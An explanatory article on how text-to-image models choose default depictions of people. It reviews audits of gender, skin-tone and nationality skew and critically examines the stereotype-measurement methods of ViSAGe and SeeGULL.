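# Default depictions in AI image generators and their pull toward stereotypes of under-represented groups

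## How an image generator decides what an unspecified person looks like

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E or Imagen, generates a picture from a short written description called the prompt. A prompt rarely specifies everything in the picture. "An Ethiopian person" specifies one person and their nationality. It leaves open the person's sex, age, build, clothes and expression, whether they look rich or poor, and whether they are standing in an office in Addis Ababa or in a field. It also leaves open the light, the framing and whether the result resembles a photograph or a painting. The picture has to show these details, so the model fills them in. A model's default is what it depicts for an attribute that the prompt leaves open.

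Researchers study defaults mainly because defaults may follow stereotypes, and may do so more for people from countries that appear little in the training data. In *ViSAGe*, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) gave Stable Diffusion prompts of this form for 135 nationalities. Judging what such an experiment can show requires some knowledge of how the model produces a picture.

### From caption to picture

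Developers train text-to-image models on very large sets of captioned images. The captions used to come mostly from the web pages where the images appeared, but many developers now have a second model write them. For their controlled experiments in *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) pooled 168 million images from 12 public datasets and had a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) write one long caption for each. Few developers disclose this much about their training data. As Zeng and colleagues point out, many leading developers publish a model's weights but not its training data, so outsiders usually can't check which pictures were paired with the word "Ethiopian".

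An image generator learns from captions which appearances go with which words. If most of the training images with "Ethiopian" in the caption show farmers, the generator will link the word to fields and farm clothes, even if nobody wrote that Ethiopians are farmers.

A text encoder first turns the prompt into numbers, roughly one list per word or piece of a word. The generator uses these numbers to steer the picture. Early generators used the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Later ones used T5, a model trained on text alone, and the newest often use a large language model. Developers usually train the encoder beforehand on other data, so it can add associations from that data to the word "Ethiopian".

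Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design behind Stable Diffusion. Training goes like this:

1. A compressor shrinks the image to a small grid of numbers. At a shrinking factor of 8, an image 512 pixels square becomes a grid 64 cells square.
2. The training program adds random noise to the grid, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that almost nothing of the image survives.
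3. A neural network receives the noisy grid, the noise level and the encoded caption, and estimates the noise.
4. The program adjusts the network to make the estimate better.

In symbols, training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise the program added, $z_t$ the noisy grid at noise level $t$, $\tau(y)$ the encoding of caption $y$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate of that noise. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images, captions, noise and noise levels.

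The default starts with this objective. At a low noise level, the grid still shows what the person is wearing, but at a high one it shows almost nothing, and the caption is the best evidence left. The estimate with the smallest squared error is then an average over all the images that could have gone with that caption, weighted by how common they were in training, so whatever usually appeared with "Ethiopian" gets the most weight.

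Generation runs the process backwards. The program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise, removes a portion of it, and repeats. Zeng and colleagues used 250 such steps in their experiments. At each step, a mechanism called cross-attention lets every part of the unfinished picture draw on the most relevant parts of the prompt. A decoder then expands the finished grid into pixels. Most leading systems now use a somewhat different training method, flow matching, in which the network estimates a direction from noise towards an image, but the prompt and the random start play the same roles. With either method, the shirt, the face and the street emerge from the noise together, without a separate stage at which the program picks clothes from a list.

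### A default belongs to many pictures

Because the starting point is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, so each prompt defines a probability distribution over pictures. In *OASIS Uncovers*, Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) write this distribution as $p_M(I \mid T(c))$, the probability that model $M$ produces image $I$ from a prompt $T(c)$ that names a concept $c$, such as a nationality, without mentioning a stereotype about it. A default is a property of this distribution, so any single picture is only weak evidence of what the default is.

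Suppose a model puts "an Ethiopian person" in a village 80 times out of 100. Someone who asks for one picture has a one-in-five chance of getting another setting and missing the pattern. Someone who asks for five pictures will get five villages about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), and may wrongly conclude that the model can't draw anything else. Larger samples give more precise estimates, but the improvement is slow. Jha and colleagues had people annotate 15 pictures per nationality. If an attribute appears in half of a model's pictures, an estimate from 15 independent ones has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

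A model that learned its training data perfectly and sampled from it faithfully would reproduce the mix of images paired with such captions. Real systems depart from that mix. One reason is guidance, a sampling setting that makes the picture match the prompt more closely but usually reduces variety. Another is that many commercial services have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it.

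### Unmarked defaults, group defaults and markedness

Image generators have two kinds of default. The unmarked default is who or what appears when the prompt names no group or country, as in "a person". The group default is how a named group appears when the prompt gives no other detail about it, as in "an Ethiopian person" or "a Mexican person".

A group can fare badly both in the pictures a generator makes of "a person" and in those it makes when the prompt names the group. A generator could make a thousand pictures of "a person" in which nobody looks as if they might be Ethiopian, and a thousand pictures of "an Ethiopian person" in which nearly everyone is very thin, an attribute that *ViSAGe* lists as a stereotype of Ethiopians. Fixing one problem need not fix the other. For example, a developer could add Ethiopians to the pictures of "a person" and make every one of them very thin.

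Showing that a model leaves out a group is also difficult. Less than 2% of the world's people live in Ethiopia, so even a model that drew people in proportion to world population would usually produce 15 pictures of "a person" with no Ethiopian among them. Nationality also isn't visible, so researchers have to infer it from skin tone, dress, setting or resemblance to other pictures, all of which are rough proxies.

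The word "unmarked" comes from linguistics. English marks the plural with an -s and leaves the singular unmarked. Similarly, "lioness" marks the female, while "lion" can mean either the male or the species. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) trace the idea to Nikolai Trubetzkoy, who applied it to the sounds of language. Roman Jakobson extended it to meaning, and later writers applied it to society, where markedness is the habit of naming only what departs from an assumed norm. In the standard example, given in *Marked Personas* (2023), American texts typically refer to white people without mentioning race but often mention it for everyone else.

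What counts as the norm depends on who is writing the caption. An Ethiopian posting a picture of a friend for other Ethiopians has little reason to write "Ethiopian", but a foreign photographer or a travel agency has a reason to. Pictures captioned with the word therefore probably over-represent those taken by outsiders and those in which being Ethiopian is the point. The same applies to dominant groups, so "an American person" may well produce more flags than "a person" does. But a dominant group also has all the images whose captions don't name it, and those can shape what "a person" looks like. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) raises this concern, describing generic labels as carriers of dominant norms.

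Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, extend markedness from people to whole scenes. They treat an English prompt that names no place, such as "a living room", as unmarked, and the same prompt with a country added as marked. They focus on asymmetry, where some countries differ from the unmarked baseline much more than others. They stress that a large difference is not itself a fault, since a living room in Italy perhaps should look different.

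### Skew, stereotype and low variety

People often use "bias" for three separate properties of a set of pictures. Dehdashtian and colleagues distinguish them using the familiar stereotype that doctors are men.

A skew is an unequal share. If 80 of 100 pictures of "a doctor" show women, the set is skewed towards women, even though the stereotype is that doctors are men. Whether a share counts as skewed also depends on what it is compared with. Dehdashtian and colleagues call a set unbiased when every category has an equal share, but someone could also compare the set with the actual workforce.

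A stereotype is a generalised belief about a group, such as the belief that doctors are men. Dehdashtian and colleagues count a set of pictures as stereotyped if it exaggerates the real proportions in the direction of such a belief. If 60 of every 100 doctors in a country are men, a set of 100 doctor pictures that shows 95 men is stereotyped, but one that shows 60 men is not, even though the shares are unequal. Pictures can directly show only stereotypes about visual attributes, such as wearing a sombrero, and not those about traits such as kindness.

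Low variety means that the pictures are all alike, which can happen even when the sexes are perfectly balanced. For example, a model could draw the same man 50 times and the same woman 50 times, always in the same white coat and corridor.

Researchers differ somewhat on how narrowness relates to stereotyping. Urman and colleagues treat narrowness, which they call flattening, as necessary for stereotyping. In their account, a culture is first reduced to a small repertoire, and the result is a stereotype if that repertoire consists of familiar tropes. Dehdashtian and colleagues measure the two separately. In their view, a set of images showing a hundred Mexicans of every age, build and profession, all in sombreros, would be stereotyped but otherwise varied. Separating the two seems more useful for finding causes, since a sampling setting might reduce variety without adding any stereotype that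 wasn't already common in the distribution.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Comparing thousands of pictures by eye is impractical, so researchers often compare their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text, so that similar items lie close together. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, the usual tool, which places images and texts in the same space. Its developers trained it on 400 million captioned images from the English-language internet. Training moved each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch.

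Closeness here usually means cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two lengths. A value of 1, the maximum, means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. A photograph of a man in a street has the embedding (3, 4), the caption "a photo of a person" has (4, 3), and the caption "a photo of an Ethiopian person" has (0, 5). All three have length 5.

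| Comparison | Sum of products | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and "a photo of a person" | 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Photograph and "a photo of an Ethiopian person" | 3×0 + 4×5 = 20 | 20/25 = 0.80 |

The neutral caption fits better, so in this toy space the man counts as simply a person. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeats this comparison over many photographs of a group and reports the fraction for which the neutral caption fits better. It calls a high fraction "high markedness", although linguists would call such a group unmarked.

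The same arithmetic works on sets of pictures. Wolfe and Caliskan average the similarities of all pairs within a set to get the set's self-similarity. For three pictures at (3, 4), (4, 3) and (5, 0), the pairwise similarities are 0.96, 0.60 and 0.80, with a mean of about 0.79. A higher mean indicates less variety. Jha and colleagues instead average the similarities between pictures in two different sets, such as pictures of "an Ethiopian person" and pictures from a prompt that spells out a stereotype.

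Each of these scores combines clothes, pose, background and lighting, so it can't show which of them made two pictures alike. Dehdashtian and colleagues warn that CLIP's scores for rival descriptions are often very close together, and the original CLIP paper cautions that the choice of labels and cut-offs can change the model's output. CLIP also learned from web captions, which reflect people's choices about whom to name, so it may share some of the biases that researchers use it to measure.

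### Global North and Global South

Much of this research compares the Global North, roughly the richer industrialised countries, with the Global South, roughly everywhere else. The American activist Carl Oglesby apparently coined "Global South" in 1969. A 1980 report by an international commission under Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, popularised a map with a line between the two. The line doesn't follow the equator, since it puts India in the South and Australia in the North.

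Patrick and Huggins (2023), in *The Term "Global South" Is Surging. It Should Be Retired*, object that the label groups countries with little in common, such as Malaysia, with an income per head of $28,150 after adjustment for local prices, and Zambia, with $3,250. Patrick took a more favourable view a year later in *A Closer Look at the Global South* (Hogan and Patrick, 2024), which concedes the diversity but argues that the term was never a rigid list and instead expresses a shared grievance about a world order still marked by colonial rule. That is a reasonable defence of the term in politics, but it is less help to someone who has to sort 135 nationalities into two groups.

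Official lists of developed and developing economies can stand in for a North-South divide, but they change. UNCTAD's *Development and Globalization* (2016), from the United Nations body for trade and development, left South Korea out of the developed group and put Georgia and much of the former Soviet Union in a separate group of "transition economies". UNCTAD's *Country classification* now has only two groups and counts South Korea as developed. Among image researchers, Jha and colleagues use "global south" without defining it, while Urman and colleagues write of the "Global South or Global East". An average for "the South" can therefore change depending on where a few countries are placed, so it is worth looking at results for single nationalities too. The divide also sorts countries by wealth and political history, which are not the same as the number of captioned pictures of their people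 a model has learned from.

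## Who appears when the prompt names no group

Given the prompt "a person", current image generators draw a narrow range of people, and the range differs between models. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Roberto Balestri tested two commercial generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as they stood in late January 2026. He used the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". He generated 400 images per prompt with each model, 3,200 in total, and labeled each face by gender, race and age using DeepFace, an open-source face-analysis program.

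Gemini drew women in 93.7% of its images, while GPT Image drew men in 70.6%. The pooled figure of 61.5% women is a mild skew that matches neither model. Prompt wording also made a large difference for GPT Image.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

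Each figure is based on 400 images, so the margin of error is at most about 5 points, and chance can't explain the gaps in the GPT Image column. An auditor who tested only "someone" would have concluded that GPT Image defaults to women. Both models drew the most men for "a human being" and the fewest for "someone", so they may have learned similar associations with these words even though they lean in opposite directions overall.

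DeepFace labelled nearly everyone in both models' images as white, with 95.9% for Gemini and 96.9% for GPT Image. It labelled no one in Gemini's 1,600 images as Black or Asian, and 38 people in GPT Image's as Black and 6 as Asian. Most of the people looked like young adults, with an average age of about 27 for Gemini and 32 for GPT Image.

Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male skew in its training data, and that GPT Image may follow its data more closely. The images can't confirm either guess, and automatic prompt rewriting could produce the same pattern. The figures may also be out of date, because both companies have released successors, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, which are among the 27 systems audited in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026).

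### Occupations

Prompts that name a job usually produce images of men. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, from version 1.5 (2022) to version 3 Medium (2024). They combined 20 jobs with five neutral phrasings, such as "a headshot of a nurse", and generated 20 images per combination with each model, for a total of 8,000. DeepFace labelled 76.4% of the people as men, and 57.6% even for ten jobs traditionally associated with women.

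| Model | Men | Average distance from a 50/50 split | Women, compared with the US workforce | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 27.1 points too few | 56.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | 27.6 points too few | 57.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | 31.2 points too few | 60.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | 20.4 points too few | 62.0% |

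Gupta and Brown ran every model at 512 by 512 pixels, although Stability AI designed the two later ones for images of 1,024 by 1,024. This weakens the comparison between generations, because the later models may have performed worse than they do in normal use.

*BiasIG* (2026) tested eight open models, including Stable Diffusion XL, and found all except Stable Diffusion 1.5 fairly balanced by sex but weak on racial diversity. By contrast, Gupta and Brown found that XL depicted men most often of the four models they tested. The two audits used different prompts and scores, and given how much rewording changed GPT Image's results, either ranking could depend on the prompts.

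Evidence on commercial models is thinner. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) prompted Midjourney for 67 occupations, once by naming the job and once by describing the work. Men appeared in 73.9% of the 134 images, with 82.1% when the prompt named the job and 65.7% when it described the work. Gupta and Brown also tested GPT Image 1, with 20 images for each of five jobs. Men made up 80% of its programmers, compared with 97–100% for the Stable Diffusion models, but all of its construction workers. A model that defaults to men may still draw a female programmer on request, and *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) covers both stereotyped defaults and prompt following.

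The male skew dates back to the first widely used generators. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) generated portraits for 146 occupations, had a captioning model describe them, and counted words such as "man" and "woman". Of the captions that mentioned gender, 38% described women for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for version 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2. Women's average share of the US workforce in those occupations was 47%.

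Even when a prompt names no ethnic group, the default skin colour can depend on the status of the social role it describes. In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) ran 40 prompts, such as "a doctor", "a felon" and "a refugee", through Stable Diffusion XL. They aligned the faces for each prompt and took the median colour at every pixel to make one composite portrait. Composites for criminal and marginalised roles had darker skin than the rest, and those for white-collar jobs had lighter skin. The type of role accounted for 59% of the variation in skin tone.

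The classifier labeled only six of the 40 composites as female. Because each composite is a median of the pictures for one prompt, this figure doesn't measure the share of women across all the pictures. If 60 of 100 pictures of a lawyer show men, the composite may well look like a man, with little trace of the 40 women.

### Everyday scenes

Jobs are an extreme case. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,217 gender-neutral prompts that put "a person" in an everyday activity, in a place, beside an object or in a job. They generated 200 images per prompt with each of five open models, two versions of Flux and three of Stable Diffusion. They then removed images with no identifiable person and images that showed both men and women, which left about 2.29 million of the 3.2 million. The results therefore exclude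 mixed-gender couples and families.

The activities followed familiar gender stereotypes. Women made up 88% of the people looking after babies, 85% of those doing crafts and 68% of those doing laundry, but only 8% of those repairing cars and 2% of those playing football. They made up 24% of the people in activities to do with making money. Prompts about places produced far more men than women overall, though schools, the group with the highest share of women, reached 68%. Prompts that paired a person with an object were the most balanced, with women typically in about 40% of the images. Most jobs produced almost only men, while nursing jobs produced 96% women.

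The five models produced largely similar gender patterns across jobs, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.95. Changing "a person" to "an individual" or "someone" made little difference on average, but it made more of a difference in GPT Image 1.5. One plausible reason is that the activity in "a person mowing the lawn" is already a strong cue, whereas "someone, photorealistic" has almost no cue besides the pronoun.

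### Which countries the default resembles

Gender is easier to count than nationality. For *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 50 images for "a front-facing photo of a person" and 50 for each of many prompts that added a gender, a continent or one of 27 countries. To measure how closely two sets resembled each other, they averaged the CLIP cosine similarity between every image in one set and every image in the other, 2,500 pairs per comparison.

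Images of "a person" were most similar to images of a person from the United States (0.77) and Australia (0.74), and least similar to those of a person from Ethiopia (0.34) and Papua New Guinea (0.31). By continent, Europe scored 0.71, North America 0.68 and Africa 0.41. The gap between men (0.64) and women (0.59) was smaller, but nonbinary people scored only 0.41. Images of "a person from Oceania" were also far more similar to those of an Australian (0.77) than to those of a Papua New Guinean (0.31).

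Two effects could lower the similarity score for Ethiopians. They may be absent from the pictures of "a person", or the model may draw "a person from Ethiopia" in such a stereotyped way that the pictures resemble little else. Ghosh and Caliskan did find that the Ethiopian pictures varied much less among themselves than the American ones, and that the default pictures of some groups were sexualised. A detector of sexual content gave pictures of "a woman from Venezuela" an average score of 0.77, against 0.16 for "a woman from the UK". But when they checked the similarity scores by eye, they found that the pictures of "a person" and its closest matches showed light-skinned people, which supports the first explanation.

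In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 participants in 27 countries to rate how well images from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion matched their own surroundings. The images showed a house, a road, a city and seven other common things, and the scale ran from 1 (not at all) to 5.

When the prompt named no country, the average rating was 2.39. The United States had the highest rating, 3.35, followed by India at about 3.2 and Canada at 2.8. Greece and Japan had the lowest, at just under 2. DALL-E 2's images of houses scored 3.95 in the United States and Canada and 2.09 elsewhere. Urman and colleagues later found that the United States was also the least-marked context in rewritten prompts.

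India's second place is hard to explain by national wealth. Basu and colleagues found no correlation between a country's rating and its income per head (−0.03), but a fairly strong one with its population (0.64). They suggest that populous countries may supply more training images. However, the sample was poorly suited to detecting an income effect, because the researchers tried to recruit in 88 countries and found few or no participants in most of the poorer ones, including Ethiopia. Raters in different countries may also use a five-point scale differently, and Indians who do paid online surveys may not live in typical Indian surroundings.

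Basu and colleagues also tested whether CLIP could replace the raters. For pairs of images, it picked the one that people found more representative only 52.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their test compared images with written descriptions, whereas Ghosh and Caliskan compared images with other images. Even so, the result is a reason to trust the large gaps in CLIP scores more than the small ones, such as the 0.05 between men and women.

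### What a label can show

The people in generated pictures don't exist, so they can't be asked their gender or ethnicity. Luccioni and colleagues conclude that they have no inherent gender or ethnicity, only features that viewers read as social markers. To avoid assigning labels, the team generated 2,040 images from prompts that named genders and ethnicities, sorted them into 24 clusters by visual similarity, and checked which clusters the pictures generated from occupation prompts fell into. Ghosh and Caliskan also declined to classify faces by gender or race, and described them only as lighter- or darker-skinned.

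Most large audits assign labels, which measure how a person would probably look to others. For binary gender this can work well. The vision-language model that Girrbach and colleagues used agreed with human labels on 228 of 229 test images. They showed it only the cropped figure so that a kitchen or garage in the background couldn't influence the answer. The model almost never chose "nonbinary" when they offered that option, so the method can't measure how often nonbinary people appear.

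Gupta and Brown had weaker checks. One of them reviewed 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. They also used a DeepFace setting that returns a label even when the program finds no face. Errors of that size wouldn't reverse the majority when 76% of the images show men, but they could for jobs near 50%.

Race and skin tone are harder to assess. Balestri measured skin colour separately from DeepFace's race labels, first correcting each picture's colours using the brightest parts of the background and masking out the eyes, lips and eyebrows. The main remaining colour was then matched to standard scales, including the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). For the prompt "a person", 94% of GPT Image's pictures fell into types I and II, compared with 28% of Gemini's. Another 71% of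 Gemini's pictures were type III or darker. Gemini's results were paler for the other three prompts, with 51–69% of pictures in types I and II.

DeepFace classified nearly all the people in Gemini's images as white, while the colour measurement put about 45% of them outside the two palest skin types. These results don't strictly conflict, since many white people have type III skin. Balestri also noticed that the women often wore blush and warm-toned make-up, which the measurement counts as skin. The background correction can also shift the result if, for example, the wall is cream, because it relies on the brightest area being roughly white. The two models look equally uniform by race label, but Gemini looks considerably more varied by skin tone.

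### Equal, national and world shares

Even with perfect labels, a skew exists only relative to some expected share. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew women in 65 of its 100 pictures of nurses. That is 15 more than an equal split would give, but since women are 87% of nurses in the US workforce, it is 22 fewer than a match with that workforce would give.

The choice of baseline also affects whether newer models look fairer. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is an average of 29.1 points away from a 50/50 split in each job, about the same as version 1.5 at 28.9. Compared with the US workforce, though, it is clearly better, underrepresenting women by 20.4 points instead of 27.1. It drew mostly women for seven of the ten traditionally female jobs, which brings those jobs closer to the workforce but not necessarily closer to 50%. The title *Newer Is Not Fairer* therefore fits the first measure better than the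 second.

For race and nationality, the world population is a third candidate. DeepFace, which sorts faces into six groups, labelled 0.7% of Gupta and Brown's 8,000 pictures (about 56) as "Indian".

| Reference | Expected share | Expected pictures | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| US population | about 1.4% | about 112 | half the expected number |
| Equal split across six labels | 16.7% | 1,333 | about 24 times too few |
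| World population | about 18% | about 1,440 | about 26 times too few |

White people made up 59.1% of the same pictures, which is 3.5 times an equal share but close to the roughly 58% of US residents who are white and not Hispanic. There is no agreed worldwide count of white people, but Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together have only about 14% of the world's population.

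Each reference has drawbacks. *INFELM* (2025) treats equal shares for every group as the ideal, which needs no outside data but depends on the list of groups. With DeepFace's list, the target is a sixth of the pictures for Indians and a sixth for all Black people worldwide. If DeepFace had counted Indians as Asian, their target would have been much lower.

Using a national share as the benchmark ties a global product to one country and makes that country's inequalities the goal. The right figure can also be hard to find. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown used 46% women, which they got by blending the shares for janitors (29%) and for maids and housekeepers (89%).

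Models can also exaggerate a job's national gender majority, whether male or female, and an average across jobs hides this. In Girrbach and colleagues' comparison with US data on 365 jobs, the five models overstated the male majority in roughly 80–90% of mostly male jobs and the female majority in about 40–60% of mostly female jobs.

The choice of reference matters much less for the prompt "a person". Women are about half of the population in the United States and in the world, so Gemini's 94% women and GPT Image's 71% men are skewed by any of the three standards. A set of pictures in which 96% of the people look white is also skewed by any of them.

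Depicting groups in proportion to their share of the world's population would do little for users in most countries, though it seems the most natural target for a generator with users everywhere. Even in Addis Ababa, a user who asked for "a person" would rarely get an Ethiopian, and would have to add "Ethiopian" to the prompt to get one reliably.

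## Which stereotypes appear when a nationality is named

Researchers testing whether a model's pictures of a named nationality follow stereotypes need a list of stereotypes to look for and a baseline for the counts. Jha and colleagues compared stereotypical attributes with random ones, while Dehdashtian and colleagues compared each attribute's share of the images with its share in real life. The choice seems to matter a lot, because the two studies rank Indians, Mexicans and Iranians in opposite orders.

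### Where the list comes from

The stereotypes in *ViSAGe* come from an earlier dataset, *SeeGULL*. Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) built *SeeGULL* with the help of language models because older lists covered few countries outside the West. They started with 100 known stereotypes, each a pair of group and attribute, such as "Mexicans, sombrero". They gave three language models two of these pairs at a time and had the models continue the pattern. This produced about 81,000 candidates, including some about US and Indian states, but many were noise.

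The team then took the 1,000 candidates per world region that were most distinctive of a country. Three people living in the region judged whether each candidate was a common belief in society, regardless of whether they shared it. The resulting list has 7,750 stereotypes about 179 groups. Only one of the three annotators had to consider a stereotype common for it to be included, and all three agreed on only 1,171.

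The answers also depended on where the annotators lived. The team compared annotators in each region with people from that region who had moved to North America. All three emigrants recognised "Indians smell bad" as a common stereotype, but none of the three annotators in the region did. Two of the three annotators in the region recognised "Iranians are cruel", but none of the emigrants did.

SeeGULL has 1,994 distinct attributes, most of which can't be seen in a picture. Jha and colleagues had three annotators rate whether each attribute could be depicted in an image, and kept the 385 on which all three agreed. "Poor" and "fashionable" passed, although a viewer has to infer them from other things in the picture.

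The list of visual stereotypes is very uneven, with 63 attributes for Australians, 46 for Mexicans and 27 for Ethiopians, but only one for about 30 of the groups. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) ran into these gaps in *SoS*, when they reused the list on newer open models. They found 61.9% of the listed stereotypes of Chinese people in images that FLUX.1 made from Chinese-language prompts. They found none in its images from Finnish prompts, but the list has only one for Finns, a sauna. The models often produced snowy forests from Finnish prompts, a strong default that the list didn't include.

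"Thin", "skinny" and "underweight" are all listed as stereotypes of Sudanese people, so one visible trait can count three times. Other lists cover fewer nationalities. *IMPLICIT-Bench* takes its 1,831 sets of prompts from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which *SeeGULL* reports cover 36 and 46 national groups respectively.

### How *ViSAGe* counts

Jha and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 15 images per group, five for each of three phrasings, such as "a photo of an Ethiopian person", "a portrait of an Ethiopian person" and "an Ethiopian person". Annotators saw each image with five attributes at a time. Half of all the attributes for a group were its visual stereotypes, and the rest were picked at random from visual attributes not associated with it. Without being told the nationality, the annotators ticked the attributes they thought the image showed and drew a box around the evidence.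 Three annotators judged each of the 40,057 image-attribute pairs.

If an attribute $a$ came up $n$ times for a group $g$ and annotators ticked it $k$ times, its likelihood is

$$L(a, g) = \frac{k}{n}$$

Averaging over the group's stereotypical attributes gives $L(\text{stereo}, g)$, and averaging over an equal number of random ones gives $L(\text{random}, g)$. The stereotypical tendency is the ratio of the two:

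$$\theta_g = \frac{L(\text{stereo}, g)}{L(\text{random}, g)}$$

Three annotators checked 15 images of Bangladeshis for each attribute, making 45 judgments per attribute. "Poor" had a likelihood of about 0.5, so they ticked it 22 or 23 times. The likelihood averaged 0.26 across all the visual stereotypes of Bangladeshis and 0.03 across the random attributes. The published ratio of these averages is 7.38, calculated from unrounded figures.

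The formula pools images and annotators, so a likelihood of 0.5 could mean either that half the images look poor or that annotators disagreed about nearly every image.

Jha and colleagues report that stereotypical attributes were on average three times as likely to appear as random ones.

### Behind the average of three

The published results cover 105 of the 135 groups, because the calculation leaves out those with only one visual stereotype. Across these groups, stereotypical attributes have an average likelihood of about 12%, roughly three times that of random attributes (about 4%). Even a stereotypical attribute was therefore usually absent, partly because some groups have long lists of stereotypes. No picture can show all 46 visual stereotypes of Mexicans, so a model that put a sombrero on every Mexican could still have a low average.

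Averaging the groups' own ratios gives a different figure, a mean of about 7 across the 85 groups with a finite ratio. A few very large ratios pull up this mean, and the median is about 2.3.

| Group | Stereotypical attributes | Random attributes | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Togolese | 35% | 0% | undefined | 35 points |
| Liberian | 33% | under 0.5% | 75.00 | 33 points |
| "Nepali" | 32% | 5% | 5.94 | 27 points |
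| Nicaraguan | 28% | 12% | 2.28 | 16 points |
| Swedish | 10% | 0% | undefined | 10 points |
| Thai | 1% | 0% | undefined | 1 point |
| French | 6% | 7% | 0.89 | −1 point |
| "Nepal" | 3% | 4% | 0.62 | −1 point |
| Spanish | 2% | 14% | 0.12 | −12 points |

Twenty groups have no ratio because annotators ticked no random attributes for them, and the formula would divide by zero. Jha and colleagues write that the images of these groups contained only stereotypical attributes. This is true of both the Togolese and the Thai images, but annotators ticked stereotypes 35% of the time for the Togolese and 1% for the Thais. The large finite ratios are almost as unreliable. The Liberian figures, for example, are consistent with 75 ticks for stereotypes and one for a random attribute. If those were the counts, a second random tick would have halved the ratio.

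For eighteen groups, the ratio is below 1, so random attributes appeared more often than stereotypical ones. For France, the two rates are nearly equal. Each group had its own random attributes, and which ones were drawn can change the ratio severalfold. Spain's random attributes appeared in 14% of cases, well above the average of 4%, probably because they included a few that are common in portraits.

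Nepal appears twice in the results because SeeGULL has separate entries for "Nepali" and "Nepalese". Random attributes were about equally likely under both names, but stereotypical ones had a likelihood of 32% under one and 3% under the other. The ratio of stereotypical to random likelihood is therefore well above the average of three for one name and below 1 for the other. This gap seems more likely to come from different attribute lists for the two names than from Stable Diffusion drawing Nepalis and Nepalese so differently. Holtermann and colleagues merged the two entries when they reused the data. Britain has a similar problem, with ratios of 6.75 for "Britain", 2.67 for "England" and 0 for "Wales".

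Subtracting the two likelihoods would be more informative than dividing them, because it would give every group a finite value and distinguish the Togolese from the Thais. It wouldn't correct for the uneven lists or random sampling variation.

### Fifteen images, and annotators in one country

Fifteen images per group is a small sample for attributes as rare as most of these. If an attribute appears in 5% of a model's pictures of a group, there is a 46% chance that none of the 15 will show it. Having three annotators doesn't help, because they all judge the same pictures. These errors partly cancel out across 105 groups, so the average ratio of three is much more reliable than any one country's ratio. The ranking of countries means little because the individual ratios are so uncertain.

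All the annotators lived in the United States, although they identified with different nationalities. Where they lived hardly matters for recognizing a sombrero, but it could affect what they label "poor", since a house that looks poor to someone in Chicago may look ordinary to someone in Dhaka. The annotators did not know which nationality the prompt had named, which gives some protection against ticking what they expected to see, but it must have been easy to guess from many of the pictures.

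Recruiting annotators in the depicted country would help, but they might not agree. *Back to the Communities* (2025) includes an image generated from the prompt "a person in Nigeria" that one evaluator found demeaning and two did not. Their satisfaction with it ranged from 2 to 5 out of 5.

Jha and colleagues also tried replacing the annotators with software that wrote 50 captions per image and searched them for the listed stereotypes. Annotators had marked only about 45% of the stereotypes it found. It also returned "cow" and "elephant" for Indians, though the pictures didn't necessarily show either animal.

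A bigger limitation is that the ratio doesn't account for what people actually look like. "Dark" was among the most likely attributes for Sudanese people, and most Sudanese people do have dark skin, so accurate pictures would raise the ratio just as exaggerated ones would.

### Counting only the excess over reality

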